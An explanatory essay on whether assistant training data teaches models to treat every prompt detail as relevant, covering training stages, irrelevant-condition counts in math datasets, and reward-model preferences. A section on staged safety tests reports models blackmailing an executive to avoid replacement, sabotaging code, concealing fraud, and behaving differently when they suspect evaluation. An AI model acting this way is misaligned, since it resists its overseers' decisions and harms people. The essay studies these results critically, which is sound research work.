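# Does training data teach AI assistants that every detail in a prompt matters?

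## The argument and the training stages it concerns

Language-model assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude often use facts that a user includes in a prompt even when the answer does not depend on them. A small arithmetic problem illustrates the error: "Lena buys 6 notebooks at 4 dollars each. Last year the same notebooks cost 1 dollar less. How much does Lena pay?" The answer is 6 × 4 = 24 dollars, and last year's price is irrelevant. A model that makes the error subtracts 1 from 4, multiplies by 6 and answers 18.

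Last year's price is an unneeded fact, meaning a statement in the prompt that the correct response does not depend on. Researchers also call such facts distractors, irrelevant context or noise. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added irrelevant information to grade-school arithmetic problems and found that models' accuracy fell sharply. They also pointed out that researchers had mostly tested models on problems in which every piece of information mattered. The scores of those 2023 models are a poor guide to how current models perform.

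One explanation for the error is that training prompts resemble those older tests. The people who wrote the prompts had a task in mind and left out whatever it did not need. A model trained on few prompts of any other kind could learn to treat every fact it is given as something the response should use. That tendency is the relevance assumption, and the data-composition hypothesis is the claim that it arises because assistant training contains few unneeded facts. Judging the hypothesis requires knowing what assistant training consists of, especially where the prompts come from.

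### How developers train an assistant

The first and largest stage is pretraining, in which a network reads an enormous body of text and learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Nobody writes prompts for this stage. The text for *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, came to about 6 trillion tokens, roughly three quarters of it from web pages. Each training step makes the token that actually came next a little more probable, with no reward in the usual sense. The result is a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a handbook on the later stages, gives the example of a base model that follows a question about the capital of France with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because quiz questions tend to come in runs. Web text is full of facts that aren't needed to answer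 any particular question, such as the family history attached to a recipe. It also contains textbook exercises and fiction, whose authors choose their details with care.

Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning, trains the base model to answer prompts. Developers collect prompts paired with good responses, and the model learns to imitate the responses. The model still learns by predicting the next token, as in pretraining, but only its predictions of the response count toward the loss. The prompts still matter because they determine when a given response is right.

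The sources of training prompts have changed over the years. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), hired labelers wrote the first prompts because customers seldom submitted instructions to the earlier models. OpenAI then added prompts from customers, bringing the total to about 13,000 training prompts, and told labelers to skip any whose task was very unclear. Newer datasets are far larger. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) breaks down Olmo 3's instruction data, about 2.1 million examples, by source. Some 302,000 come from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with ChatGPT, and much of the rest comes from sets that developers built for coding, science, tool use and other tasks. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) documents a full training pipeline at Amazon whose instruction stage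 uses 9 million examples from 17 public datasets. Other models generated many of the responses in those datasets.

In preference training the model learns from judgements about which of several responses is better. InstructGPT's labelers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and OpenAI used the rankings, over some 33,000 prompts, to train a reward model, a second network that gives any response a score. The difference between two scores stands for the odds that a labeler would prefer one response to the other:

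$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two responses with equal scores have an even chance of being preferred, and a lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%. The assistant then wrote responses to another 31,000 prompts, all from customers, with the reward model's score as the reward. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from the instruction-tuned version. So the assistant is rewarded for what the reward model predicts people will like. Chang and colleagues at Amazon used an existing open reward model and collected no new human judgements.

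The remaining stage is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. Chang and colleagues used about 121,000 reasoning prompts: 58,000 in mathematics, 43,000 in science and 20,000 logic puzzles. They gathered the mathematics and science problems mostly from public collections, and programs generated the puzzles. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with a deduction for needless length. A model that answers 18 to the notebook problem would receive no reward, so training at this stage would discourage the error on any prompts where it could occur.

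Filtering determines which problems the model sees. Amazon's team dropped problems that a strong outside model never solved, as well as problems that the model in training either never solved or solved more than 80% of the time. Problems with unneeded facts can pass this filter. If such a fact misled the model on half its attempts, the problem would fall within the range that the team keeps.

### Four claims in one hypothesis

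The data-composition hypothesis is really a chain of four claims, and each could fail on its own:

1. The people and programs that produce training prompts write them for a purpose.
2. Unneeded facts are therefore rare in those prompts.
3. Training turns that rarity into a habit of using whatever the prompt supplies.
4. The habit carries over to prompts of other kinds, such as a long email thread or the files that an AI agent reads in the course of a job.

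Almost any prompt has some purpose, so the opening claim is informative only if it also means that the writer knows what the answer requires. Someone writing a mathematics exercise knows this, but someone describing a rash to a chatbot does not, and will mention a new soap, a holiday and a cat without knowing which is relevant. If a large share of training prompts came from ordinary users, that would count against the claim. WildChat's user conversations make up about a seventh of Olmo 3's instruction data, and customers wrote every prompt in InstructGPT's final step, so the claim is at best true of most training prompts.

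A writer with a clear purpose may still include unneeded facts, because the purpose may be to mislead. For one stage of Amazon's pipeline, a model played a difficult user who revised earlier requests and introduced distractors, and Chang and colleagues kept 13,000 of these conversations. When they train agents (models that act through software tools), the prompt describes all of the environment's tools, about 35 of them, though a request to make a playlist needs only a few. Neither case refutes the claim that unneeded facts are rare in training prompts, since 13,000 conversations are few beside 9 million examples and an unused tool is not quite an unneeded fact. A count of the training prompts that contain unneeded facts could refute it.

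The causal claim is harder to test. It would be weakened if base models, which have had no assistant training, were distracted by unneeded facts just as often, or if the habit survived after developers mixed plenty of unneeded facts into the training data. The reasoning is also incomplete. When a prompt contains only needed facts, a model that uses everything and a model that picks out what matters reach the same answer and get the same reward. The rarity of unneeded facts in training therefore allows the habit, but something else must cause it.

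A model that is misled by stray details in short word problems but ignores them everywhere else would be evidence against the habit carrying over. Work on a different behaviour suggests that transfer is hard to predict. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied why safety training at the AI company Anthropic had failed to prevent bad conduct in simulated agent tasks. They attributed the failure mainly to training data that was almost all ordinary chat, because what the model learned from it had not carried over to tasks with tools. Yet one small set of chats, in which users ask for advice on ethical dilemmas, improved conduct in the agent tests as much as a set 28 times larger that imitated the tests. Training on chat sometimes changes behaviour in agent tasks and sometimes doesn't, so researchers have to test for a habit learned from exercises in each new setting.

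### When the assumption is sound

People reasonably assume that what they are told is relevant. The philosopher Paul Grice described conversation as a cooperative activity in which speakers follow certain maxims. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) words his maxim of relation as "Be relevant in your utterance." If a driver says the car is out of petrol and a passer-by mentions a garage round the corner, the driver concludes that the garage is open, because the remark would otherwise be pointless. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson later built a theory of communication on the presumption that what a speaker offers is worth the listener's effort. By this standard, a helpful answer to the notebook problem might well mention that Lena pays 24 dollars, 6 more than she would have paid at last year's price. The mistake is letting last year's price change the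 total. The assumption of relevance is less justified when no single speaker has chosen the details, as with search results or somebody's whole inbox.

### Planted details in tests of misbehaviour

Staged safety tests are an awkward case because the model's inbox looks like unselected material, but a researcher wrote every message in it. The best-known example is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study of 16 models from several developers. Each model played an email agent at a fictional company. It learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it that day and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4, which had also received a goal that conflicted with the company's new direction, resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs.

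Anthropic cautioned that its prompts placed many important pieces of information side by side, which may have created a "Chekhov's gun" effect, named after the playwright's advice that a gun on the wall in the first act should go off before the end. The model may have been "naturally inclined to make use of all the information", including emails about the affair that it might otherwise have ignored. This is the same relevance assumption as in the notebook example, but with much higher stakes. If it accounts for much of the blackmail, the 96% rate is weaker evidence of what a model would do in a real office, where most compromising details never become relevant.

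The study's controls rule out the simplest version of this argument, that models act on every fact in a prompt. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone, although the compromising emails about the affair were still there. The prompts also contained routine company emails that had nothing to do with the plot. A subtler version is still possible, because the control also removed the only reason to use the affair. A model might ignore a stray detail but still assume that it is supposed to combine two striking details that fit together.

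If the effect is real, it could come from pretraining rather than assistant training, since Chekhov's gun is a rule about fiction and base models are trained on a great deal of fiction. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and drew on what it had learned in pretraining about how AI characters behave. In their experiments, further training on documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude, with an emphasis on stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This is good evidence that a model's expectations about AI characters affect its behavior, but it doesn't explain why the model treated the affair as significant.

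A planted detail can also act as a hint about the test itself. Psychologists call it a demand effect when subjects change their behaviour because of cues about what the experimenter seems to want or expect. The relevance assumption requires no guess about an experimenter, but the same email could trigger either. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026), 20 models made 12,800 judgements about starting a war, with and without one sentence that mentioned an alignment test. The sentence changed which information drove the judgements. Reinforcement learning may make models more alert to such cues. The forum post *Demand characteristics* cites an experimental OpenAI model that reasoned openly about being evaluated in 2.0% of runs early in such training and 20.6% late in it.

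Whether demand effects explain the misbehaviour is less clear. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) trained four models to be more sycophantic, that is, readier to tell people what they want to hear. All four tended to become more aware of being evaluated (for one the effect was weak), but their scores on a range of misalignment measures rose by less than 5 percentage points. Anthropic's figures also do not fit a simple account in which models misbehave because they think testers expect it. When asked to decide first whether the situation was real, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that it was real and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was in an evaluation. A demand effect could still work in the opposite direction, making models behave better when they suspect a test. Neither figure bears much on the relevance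 assumption, since a model can read meaning into the affair whether or not it believes the scenario is real.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that studies of this kind too often lack the controls needed to separate a model's supposed motives from simpler explanations, such as role-play and story completion. Researchers still plant details in their scenarios. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, found that newer models sabotaged code and helped conceal fraud in simulations, and they warn that their scenarios often include details tailored to the models being tested. Another forum post, *Stated values, revealed habits*, criticizes ethical benchmarks for leaving "a trail of breadcrumbs" and proposes hiding a needle in a haystack instead. For the blackmail scenario, that might mean burying the affair among dozens of equally striking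 secrets, most of them useless to the model, and testing whether it still looks for leverage.

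## How often training prompts contain facts the answer does not need

The data-composition hypothesis depends on unneeded facts being rare in training prompts. The published counts cover mathematical word problems. *Instructing Large Language Models to Identify and Ignore Irrelevant Conditions* (Wu, Shen and Jiang, 2024) gives the share of problems in six collections that contain a condition unrelated to the solution. *How Much Do Prompting Methods Help LLMs on Quantitative Reasoning* (Song and Tavanapong, 2024) cites similar shares for four collections.

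| Collection | Contents | Wu and colleagues | Song and Tavanapong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SingleEq | grade-school algebra | 0.0% | – |
| MATH | competition problems | 3.8% | – |
| GSM8K | grade-school problems of two to eight steps | 6.2% | – |
| MAWPS | a merger of earlier collections | – | 6.5% |
| Math23K | Chinese elementary-school problems | – | 8.2% |
| AQuA | multiple-choice problems | 14.2% | – |
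| MathQA | exam-style questions, some from the GRE | – | 20.7% |
| AddSub | addition and subtraction, grades three to five | 30.9% | – |
| SVAMP | elementary problems edited to expose weak solvers | 36.7% | 44.5% |

In seven of the nine collections, at least 79% of the problems contain only conditions the answer needs, so the premise looks roughly right for exercises. GSM8K is the most widely used of these collections. Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues (2025) found it in 146 of the 213 studies they reviewed for *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems*. By Wu's count, about one GSM8K problem in sixteen has an unneeded condition.

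SVAMP deliberately has a high share of problems with facts the answer does not need. *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?* (Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal, 2021) describes how the collection was made by editing 100 existing problems to catch programs that relied on shortcuts. Adding irrelevant information was one of the nine kinds of edit.

AddSub is a better counterexample, because its problems come from websites and not from researchers trying to mislead the solver. *A Meaning-based Statistical English Math Word Problem Solver* (Liang, Wong and colleagues, 2018) reports irrelevant information in 121 of AddSub's 395 problems, which is within one problem of Wu's figure. But the same paper describes a set of 562 elementary problems with no irrelevant quantities, and *The Gap of Semantic Parsing* (2018), a survey of the field, lists another set of 600 with none. The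 share of problems with irrelevant information seems to depend heavily on who compiled the collection and why.

### Why the counts disagree

Patel and colleagues labelled 281 of SVAMP's 1,000 problems (28.1%) as containing added irrelevant information. Both later counts in the table are higher because other edits can also make a number irrelevant. For example, one problem gives the number of girls and boys at a school and says that more boys joined. The original question asked for the total number of pupils, but the edited question asks only for the number of boys, so the number of girls is now irrelevant even though it was already in the original problem.

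Song and Tavanapong took their 44.5% from *Learning to Reason Deductively* (Jie, Li and Lu, 2022), which measures the share of problems containing a quantity that the solution doesn't use. The girls count as an unused quantity under this measure. But the measure depends on the formula that comes with each problem, and some formulas are wrong. *A Diverse Corpus for Evaluating and Developing English Math Word Problem Solvers* (2021) gives an example from MathQA that asks for the 25th decimal digit of 6/11. The formula only divides 6 by 11, so the 25 looks unused even though the answer depends on it. This problem should not have affected the 44.5%, because Jie and colleagues kept only problems with correct formulas.

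Song and Tavanapong also report shares of 50.0% for SVAMP, 44.7% for MAWPS and 0.3% for GSM8K in the 300-problem samples from their own experiments. These figures are hard to reconcile with the table. The MAWPS share means 134 problems in the sample, but 6.5% of the entire 1,987-problem version that Jie and colleagues used is only about 129. (AddSub is part of MAWPS, so its 121 problems could account for nearly all of those.) The GSM8K share means one problem, whereas Wu's 6.2% would give about 19. The GSM8K sample was random, and the chance of drawing so few by luck is far below one in a million, so the two teams must have applied different rules about what counts as irrelevant.

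Even the 0.0% for SingleEq may be an artefact. Roy and Roth (2017), in *Unit Dependency Graph and its Application to Arithmetic Word Problem Solving*, point out that in the 2015 release containing these problems, irrelevant quantities are written as words and only the relevant ones as digits. A search for unused digits would therefore find none.

Wu's GSM8K count appears to cover test problems, since its total of 1,319 matches the size of the test set. *Foundation of Intelligence* (2025), a review of the field, lists another 7,473 problems for training. The figures for MATH and AQuA cover 500 and 254 problems. The training problems may well have similar shares, since they come from the same sources, but that is an assumption. No leading laboratory has published a count for its own training prompts.

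### Three prompts counted by hand

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of unit. Three invented prompts make this concrete.

The arithmetic exercise reads: "A farm has 40 hens and 25 ducks. The farmer buys 10 more ducks. How many ducks does the farm have now?" We can test whether a fact is needed by changing it and seeing whether the right answer changes. The answer here is 35, and changing the 25 or the 10 would change it, so both numbers are needed. The number of hens is not needed, because the answer would still be 35 if the farm had 400 of them.

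The writing request is: "Write a short message asking my landlord, Mr Osei, to fix the kitchen tap. It has dripped since Monday. I work nights as a nurse, so afternoons suit me best." The message needs the recipient's name, the broken tap and the preference for afternoons, but not the nursing job, because the landlord only has to know when to come. Some good messages would mention Monday to show that the problem is persistent, and others would leave it out. The test works poorly here because the request has many acceptable answers, and a fact can be useful without being necessary.

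In this passage, only the fifth sentence is needed to answer the question at the end: "The lighthouse opened in 1871. Its first keeper was Ann Reid. She stayed for thirty years. A storm wrecked the boathouse in 1902. The lamp became electric in 1934. When did the lamp become electric?"

The table shows the share of each prompt that is unneeded, measured in four units and excluding the closing questions. The last column has the figure that would appear in a table of datasets.

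| Unit counted | Farm | Landlord | Lighthouse | Prompts with something unneeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supplied text as one block | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Whole sentences | 0 of 2 | 0 or 1 of 3 | 4 of 5 | 1 or 2 of 3 |
| Separate facts | 1 of 3 | 1 or 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 3 |
| Numbers in digits | 1 of 3 | none present | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

Depending on the counting method, the same three prompts can therefore appear to have anything from no unneeded facts to unneeded facts throughout. A count of sentences misses the hens because they are mentioned in the same sentence as the ducks. The lighthouse passage is mostly unneeded, but it counts as fully relevant if the counter asks only whether the model needed the passage.

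In real data too, the share of irrelevant material depends on whether we count problems or sentences. *A Joint Probabilistic Classification Model of Relevant and Irrelevant Sentences* (2014) describes 120 problems from textbooks for grades three to five, chosen because each contained an irrelevant sentence. The share is therefore 100% by problem, but 41% by sentence (210 of 518).

None of these units measures how likely a reader is to use an unneeded fact by mistake. Song and Tavanapong tested this on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, by adding one surplus sentence to each problem. A sentence unrelated to the story, such as one about televisions, lowered accuracy by 3 to 9 percentage points depending on the collection. A sentence that copied the form of the question but concerned somebody else lowered it by 15 to 25 points. The 40 hens are a likely source of error because they resemble what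 the farm question asks for, whereas nobody would use the keeper's name to work out a date. The most useful count for the data-composition hypothesis would include only facts that a careless reader might use, but the published figures do not separate these from the rest.

### Where the prompts come from and what the filters remove

Word problems are only part of assistant training. Developers made early instruction data largely by adapting existing datasets or having models generate new data. Google's FLAN (2021) used templates to turn examples from 62 language datasets into instructions. Self-Instruct (2022) had GPT-3 generate new tasks, using a pool of 175 tasks written by people as a starting point. Stanford's Alpaca (2023) used the same approach with a newer OpenAI model to produce 52,000 examples.

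In Self-Instruct and Alpaca, the model supplied a separate input, such as a paragraph to edit, only if the task called for one. These inputs give the instruction something to work on, which fits the hypothesis well. But about 60% of Alpaca's examples have no separate input. A request for a poem about autumn, for example, contains no unneeded facts because it contains hardly any facts. Prompts like this lower the overall share of prompts with unneeded facts, but they don't give a model practice in using everything it is told, so a fairer measure would exclude them.

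A more recent recipe, Tülu 3 (2024), comes from the Allen Institute for AI, which also makes Olmo 3. It mixes public datasets and real chats with problems that a model wrote for invented people with particular jobs and interests. Its reinforcement learning on checkable tasks uses about 30,000 prompts, and half of these are the training problems of GSM8K and MATH. If Wu's shares hold for these training problems, about 750 of the 15,000, or 5%, contain an unneeded condition. With Song and Tavanapong's much lower figure for GSM8K, the share falls to about 2%. Both estimates are rough, but both are low, and they cover problems that developers used to train a model.

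The other half of those prompts combine an ordinary request with conditions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words, a required keyword or a ban on commas. Every added condition matters, but the conditions are instructions rather than facts, and the program checks only whether the response obeys them. If the request mentions that the user has a cat, the reward is the same whether the response uses that fact or ignores it. A model could therefore learn from these prompts to obey every instruction without learning to use every fact.

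Olmo 3's training data, a collection called Dolci, is public, so anyone can count how often its prompts contain facts the answer does not need. For a training experiment in *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) took a tenth of one Dolci set and put irrelevant text in front of roughly three quarters of those examples. They did not measure how much irrelevant material the examples already contained.

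If unneeded facts are rare, developers may be removing them, but the published rules give little support for this. OpenAI told InstructGPT's labelers to skip very unclear tasks. Self-Instruct filtered out tasks that involved images and instructions that were too long, too short or too similar to existing ones. Strohmaier and colleagues list GSM8K's goals as freedom from errors, varied language and moderate difficulty. A length limit might remove some surplus detail by accident, but none of these rules or goals requires writers to cut facts that the answer doesn't need.

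The convention of exercise writing seems a better explanation. Strohmaier and colleagues say that the most popular collections consist mainly of problems that solvers can answer by doing arithmetic on the given numbers, without thinking about the real situation. Schoolchildren learn this convention too. In a 1980 French study, researchers told first- and second-graders how many sheep and goats were on a ship and asked for the captain's age, and 78% of the children combined the numbers to give an answer. They may have known that this made no sense but done what a mathematics lesson seemed to require.

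Patel and colleagues trained solvers on complete math word problems, then deleted the question from each test problem, leaving only the story. The best solver still got 77.7% right on MAWPS and 64.4% on the arithmetic part of ASDiv, another elementary collection. That is possible only if the question can usually be predicted from the story. On SVAMP, where the same story appears with different questions, the best score without the question was 30.8%. The first two scores also reflect how repetitive the problems are, so they can't be converted into a share of unneeded facts, but they do suggest that exercise writers choose details to lead to one particular question.

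However, instructions themselves can be padded. *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (2023) cites a study by Yin and colleagues of NatInst-V2, a large instruction dataset in which each task has a written definition. They removed most components of these definitions and kept only the user's intent. The trained models performed as well as before or better. Most of each definition was therefore unnecessary in practice, although much of it may have been redundant rather than irrelevant. A model trained on such data sees many clauses that make no difference to the right response, contrary to the data-composition hypothesis.

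### Prompts in which most of the text is beside the point

Reading comprehension is the clearest case where prompts often contain unneeded facts. Each prompt contains a passage and a question, and often a single sentence holds the answer. *xRAG* (2024) documents a training set of about 955,000 examples, just over half of them reading comprehension. In that half, the average prompt is about 15 times as long as the answer. For SQuAD v2, a well-known set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, the prompt is 31 times as long.

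These ratios overstate how much of the text is unneeded, since a short answer can depend on a lot of text. The same training set includes DROP, whose answers are even shorter but whose questions may require the reader to count or add up events across a paragraph. In SQuAD v2, about a third of the training questions have no answer in the paragraph, and a reader has to check every sentence to be sure of that. Still, a large part of the typical passage could change without affecting the right answer, as in the lighthouse example.

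The xRAG data has a specialised purpose, which is to train a model to work with retrieved documents. But general assistants are also trained on reading comprehension through FLAN, which contains a great deal of it. Tülu 3 includes FLAN examples. *Retrieval meets Long Context Large Language Models* (2023) also includes them in its blend of 102,000 examples, and places the background text before the conversation.

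Some developers deliberately add irrelevant material. For *Generalizing From Short to Long* (2025), a study of instruction tuning on long documents, researchers hid one sentence containing a random identifier in a long essay and trained a model to retrieve it, so the answer required almost none of the prompt. *Where Does Robustness Live?* (2026) describes a set in which each question comes with five retrieved documents, all irrelevant, and the correct response is to stop immediately without answering. In a companion set, the model also receives five documents, and the target response summarizes only the parts relevant to the question.

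A training mixture with many passages and long documents may contain far more unneeded facts than needed ones, measured by volume of text. This is a serious problem for the broad claim that training prompts rarely contain unneeded facts. Such facts still appear to be rare in short problems where the writer states the facts and the question together, but common in documents attached to a question. A model could therefore learn to search a document for what it needs and still assume that everything in a short request matters.

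Under the narrower version of the claim, the habit of treating every detail as important is less likely to carry over to email threads and agents' files. These resemble attached documents much more than they resemble short exercises, and models get the most practice at ignoring details when they train on prompts with attached documents. Anyone who blames training data for a model's mistakes with a long inbox would need to explain why this practice didn't help.

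Prompts from real users, which were used to train both Olmo 3 and InstructGPT, are harder to classify. People paste in whole documents, explain their circumstances and mention things in case they matter, but they also ask many short questions with no background. Counting the unneeded facts would require a judge who knows what each answer needs. That is easy for the duck example, but a description of symptoms may take a doctor, and even the doctor may not know which details matter until after the diagnosis. Large collections of real chats probably contain many unneeded facts, but there is no published percentage to compare with the 6.2% for GSM8K.

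Software tasks contain the most unneeded information. SWE-bench, a 2023 test of whether models can fix real bugs, gives the model a user's bug report and the program's full code repository. The repositories average about 3,000 files, but human programmers' fixes changed fewer than two files on average. SWE-Gym (2024) provides 2,438 tasks of the same kind for training, with automatic tests to check each attempt. The bug reports often contain unneeded details too, because the person reporting a bug usually doesn't know its cause and includes version numbers, error messages and guesses.

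The repository figures can include files that the agent never opens, which are not part of its prompt. The prompt includes only the text that the agent reads while working toward a fix, and some of that text will concern parts of the program that turn out to be fine. Whether the agent needed that text again depends on the unit. The final code change does not depend on it, but the search may have, because ruling out one file can point to another. The agent earns its reward only if the tests pass, and an agent that tried to work every file it read into the fix would usually fail them. This training is direct practice at setting facts aside. Its effect on a model depends on how much of it the developer includes, and Tülu 3's reinforcement learning included none.

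## What preference judgements reward

Preference training rewards a response according to a grader's judgement, with no program to check whether the answer is right. The grader may be a person, a reward model trained on people's choices or another language model. This could supply the cause that the data-composition hypothesis lacks. If graders score responses higher for using every detail, training would push a model to use them all, even on prompts full of unneeded facts.

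### How a slight preference can become a habit

Suppose two responses draft the message asking a landlord to fix a dripping tap, and they are identical except that response A mentions that the tenant works nights as a nurse. Reward models usually score responses as InstructGPT's did, using the Bradley-Terry model, in which the gap between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that a rater would prefer one response to the other. Training adjusts the scores to fit raters' choices as closely as possible. If 60 of 100 raters pick A, the best fit gives A a 60% chance of being preferred, so A's score has to be higher than B's by ln(60/40), or about 0.41 points.

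The assistant then trains for a high score, minus a penalty for drifting from its earlier version. At the ideal balance between the two, its odds of writing A rather than B are its earlier odds multiplied by $(60/40)^{1/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the multiplier is about 58. An assistant that used to write A and B equally often would then mention the job about 98% of the time, even though 40 of the 100 raters preferred to leave it out. If 60 raters had preferred B instead, it would mention the job only about 2% of the time. Real training may stop well short of this ideal.

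Raters record a choice, usually without a reason, so training can reward any feature that preferred responses tend to have. Response A is both longer and more personal than B. If raters generally like long responses, the reward model may favour A even if no rater cares about the nursing job.

### Reasons to reward a mention, and reasons to punish it

Raters may also favour A because mentioning the job suggests that the assistant paid attention. Hired labelers judge answers to prompts that strangers wrote, and they might treat the details as a list of requirements. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) report in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* that they met this problem while building a test. Annotators who saw a request together with a fact about the user often assumed that the answer had to use the fact. The paper gives no figure for how often this happened.

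Grading rubrics could reward using every detail more strongly than preference judgements do. A rubric is a list of explicit criteria, such as correctness or respect for the user's constraints. A model scores the response on each criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of those scores. Someone who writes a rubric for the landlord message by going through the prompt line by line might award a point each for mentioning the tap, the afternoons, Monday and the night shifts. Response A would then beat B every time, rather than 60% of the time. But a rubric can just as easily deduct points for padding, and there seems to be no published count of how often rubrics reward facts that the answer does not need.

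Users can also dislike hearing their details repeated back to them. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a test of assistants that draw on personal data, includes tasks that measure restraint, on the grounds that a personalised response can still feel awkward, repetitive or invasive.

Research on raters' biases doesn't settle which pressure is stronger. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) brings together findings that graders favour responses that are longer or agree with the user, and that people judge assertive responses to be more factual than they are. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compares preference datasets on traits such as politeness, empathy and active engagement with the user, and the results sometimes differ. Raters in most of the datasets favour politer responses, for example, but voters in a general "arena", where people compare two models' responses, do not. None of these traits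 is the use of facts supplied in the prompt. Nobody seems to have published the obvious experiment, which would give raters ordinary prompts and pairs of responses that differ only in whether they mention an unneeded fact.

### People judging responses based on their own memories

The closest measurements come from assistants with memory. ChatGPT and similar products store facts about a user and add some to later prompts. Many of the added facts are irrelevant to the request. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people supplied facts about themselves and questions they had recently asked ChatGPT. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 then wrote two responses to each question, one with nine stored facts in the prompt and one with none. The participants, who did not know which was which, chose the response they would rather receive.

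With an ordinary prompt, which told the model to use memories where relevant, participants preferred the response with memories in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without in 41.9%, and called the rest about equal. With a more cautious prompt, they preferred the response with memories by 43.3% to 40.6%. Both gaps are too small to distinguish from chance. When a third prompt told the model to always look for ways to connect the question to the user's life, participants preferred the response without memories by 49.3% to 34.6%.

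So using people's details did not in itself make them prefer a response, and they seem to have disliked having that use forced on them. The result also depended on which model wrote the responses. Under the ordinary prompt, participants preferred Claude's responses with memories (48.1% to 36.5%) but Gemini's without (59.5% to 30.7%).

Even a fact that looks relevant can count against a response. One participant asked when to work on a presentation due the next day. The response with memories suggested starting at noon, because the participant was most productive then. The participant rated the generic response much better and gave no reason. Across the clearest choices, participants were more likely to prefer the response with memories when the memories bore on the question, and less likely when the response assumed more about them than the question established. But length and the number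 of headings predicted their choices more strongly than either of these factors, so it is hard to tell how much participants liked personal detail and how much they liked long, well-organised answers.

The design limits what these figures show about everyday use. A model picked 15 of each participant's 100 question-and-response pairs, favouring those in which memories had changed the response substantially. The instructions also told participants that the responses differed in how they used memory, which may have prompted them to look for intrusions (a demand effect). Their choices weren't very stable either. When ten participants repeated some comparisons three days later, they favoured the same response 68% of the time.

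### Reward models judging the same responses

In the same study, automatic graders judged the 291 pairs in which a participant had called one response much better. Participants had chosen the response with memories in 45.0% of these pairs. GPT-5.2, acting as a judge with the memories in its prompt, chose it in 67.2%. Skywork-Reward-V2, an open reward model, chose it in 81.1%. When the researchers removed the memories from Skywork's input and left the responses unchanged, Skywork's figure fell to 19.6%.

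This comes closest to directly measuring the pressure on assistants to use details in the prompt. The responses were identical in both conditions, so the swing of more than 60 points must come from whether the prompt included the facts. When it did, the reward model favoured the response that used them far more strongly than the users themselves did. Training an assistant against those scores would reward it for bringing up the user's details.

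The 19.6% is less surprising than it looks, because a response that mentions "your noon window" seems to invent a fact when the prompt contains no such thing. The 81.1% might have been lower if the researchers had given the stored facts a more neutral heading than "Relevant Memories", which signals to the reward model that they are relevant. No one trained an assistant on these scores, so it is unknown how much of the preference it would learn.

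Skywork was also a poor guide to what participants wanted. With the memories in its input, it picked the response they preferred 52.9% of the time, less often than if it had always chosen the response without memories (55.0%). Giving GPT-5.2 a rubric that favoured leaving memories out over forcing them in raised its accuracy only from 58.1% to 59.6%. A small model that learned from participants' choices how much weight to give each criterion reached 72.8%. Preference training could therefore teach restraint, provided the judgements come from the people whose details are being used.

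Skywork's preference for the memories may have come from its training data. Reward models also learn from collections of prompts, and if those prompts seldom contain unneeded facts, the response that uses more of the prompt will often be the better one. A reward model could then learn to assume that the details in a prompt are relevant, which would extend the data-composition hypothesis from the assistant to its grader. Another possible explanation is the general preference for longer responses, but the responses were equally long with and without the memories, which is evidence against length being the whole explanation.

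### Can models ignore a stored preference?

Feng, Gan and colleagues tested the assistants themselves with RPEval, a benchmark that pairs everyday requests with stored preferences. Depending on the item, the response should ignore the preference, take it into account alongside general advice, or let it dominate. GPT-4.1 generated the items, and people checked the 953 in the test set. In one item, a user who loves elegant tableware asks what to pack for a camping trip with a dog. The preference is irrelevant, but GPT-4.1 suggested pet bowls to match the tableware and a mini vase for flowers.

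When the correct choice was to ignore the preference, human annotators did so 86% of the time, compared with 6% to 38% for the four models. With three to eight preferences at once, all irrelevant, the annotators classified every one correctly in 75% of cases and GPT-5 in none. The annotators had a detailed written standard that the models did not, which probably widened the gap.

The paper also describes an inverse scaling effect, in which more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences, though the figures don't fit this pattern neatly. The table shows results with a prompt reminding models to consider whether the preference applies.

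| Model | Ignored an irrelevant preference, multiple choice | Ignored it when writing a response | Followed an essential preference when writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 38% | 66% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 4% | 98% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 2% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 8% | 100% |

Qwen2.5-7B, by far the smallest of the four models, did worst at multiple choice and best in written responses. It followed fewer unneeded preferences when writing, but this may not reflect better judgement, because it also missed a third of the preferences that should have dominated. The other three followed nearly every preference, whether or not it was needed. The evidence for inverse scaling is therefore weak, and all four models are now old. The written responses still fit the pattern that the relevance assumption predicts.

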